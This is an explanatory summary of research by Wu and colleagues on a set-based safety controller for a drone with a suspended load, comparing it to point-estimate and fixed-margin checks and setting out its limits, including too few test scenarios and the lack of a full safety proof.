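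The set method is more cautious than using the estimated point alone. Over 3,324 evaluations of the safety functions, it gave a safe result in 44.4 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for the estimated point. The difference is 135 evaluations in which the estimated point was safe but some other possible point was not. Wu and colleagues call these blind spots, though the drone's true state may have been safe in some of them. In a scenario where the load started at an angle of 30 degrees, the last blind spot came 0.8 seconds before the collision with the gate under the point-based controller. The set-based controller had already begun to correct the drone's course.

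A single margin does not suit all three functions. On average, the worst case was 0.070 below the estimate for vertical clearance but only 0.006 below for the swing. The fixed margin was therefore less than half what vertical clearance needed and about five times what the swing needed. The set method adjusts the margin for each function at every step, and the whole calculation takes 0.92 milliseconds, well within the 20 available.

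Five scenarios are too few to estimate how often any of these controllers would crash. The fixed margin was a weak baseline, because Wu and colleagues set it to the average gap between the estimate and the worst case. A separate margin for each function, based on the largest gap, would have been a stronger one. The point-based controller failed the easiest scenario, where the drone's path became unstable, but passed the next one, so blind spots may not explain all its failures.

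The method also lacks a complete safety proof. The check covers every activation that the assumed measurement errors allow, but the controller predicts the next activation with a simple linear model. Its predictions were off by up to 2.46, while typical margins in the safety functions are below 0.1. Wu and colleagues say this error is too large for their theorem to guarantee the physical drone's safety.
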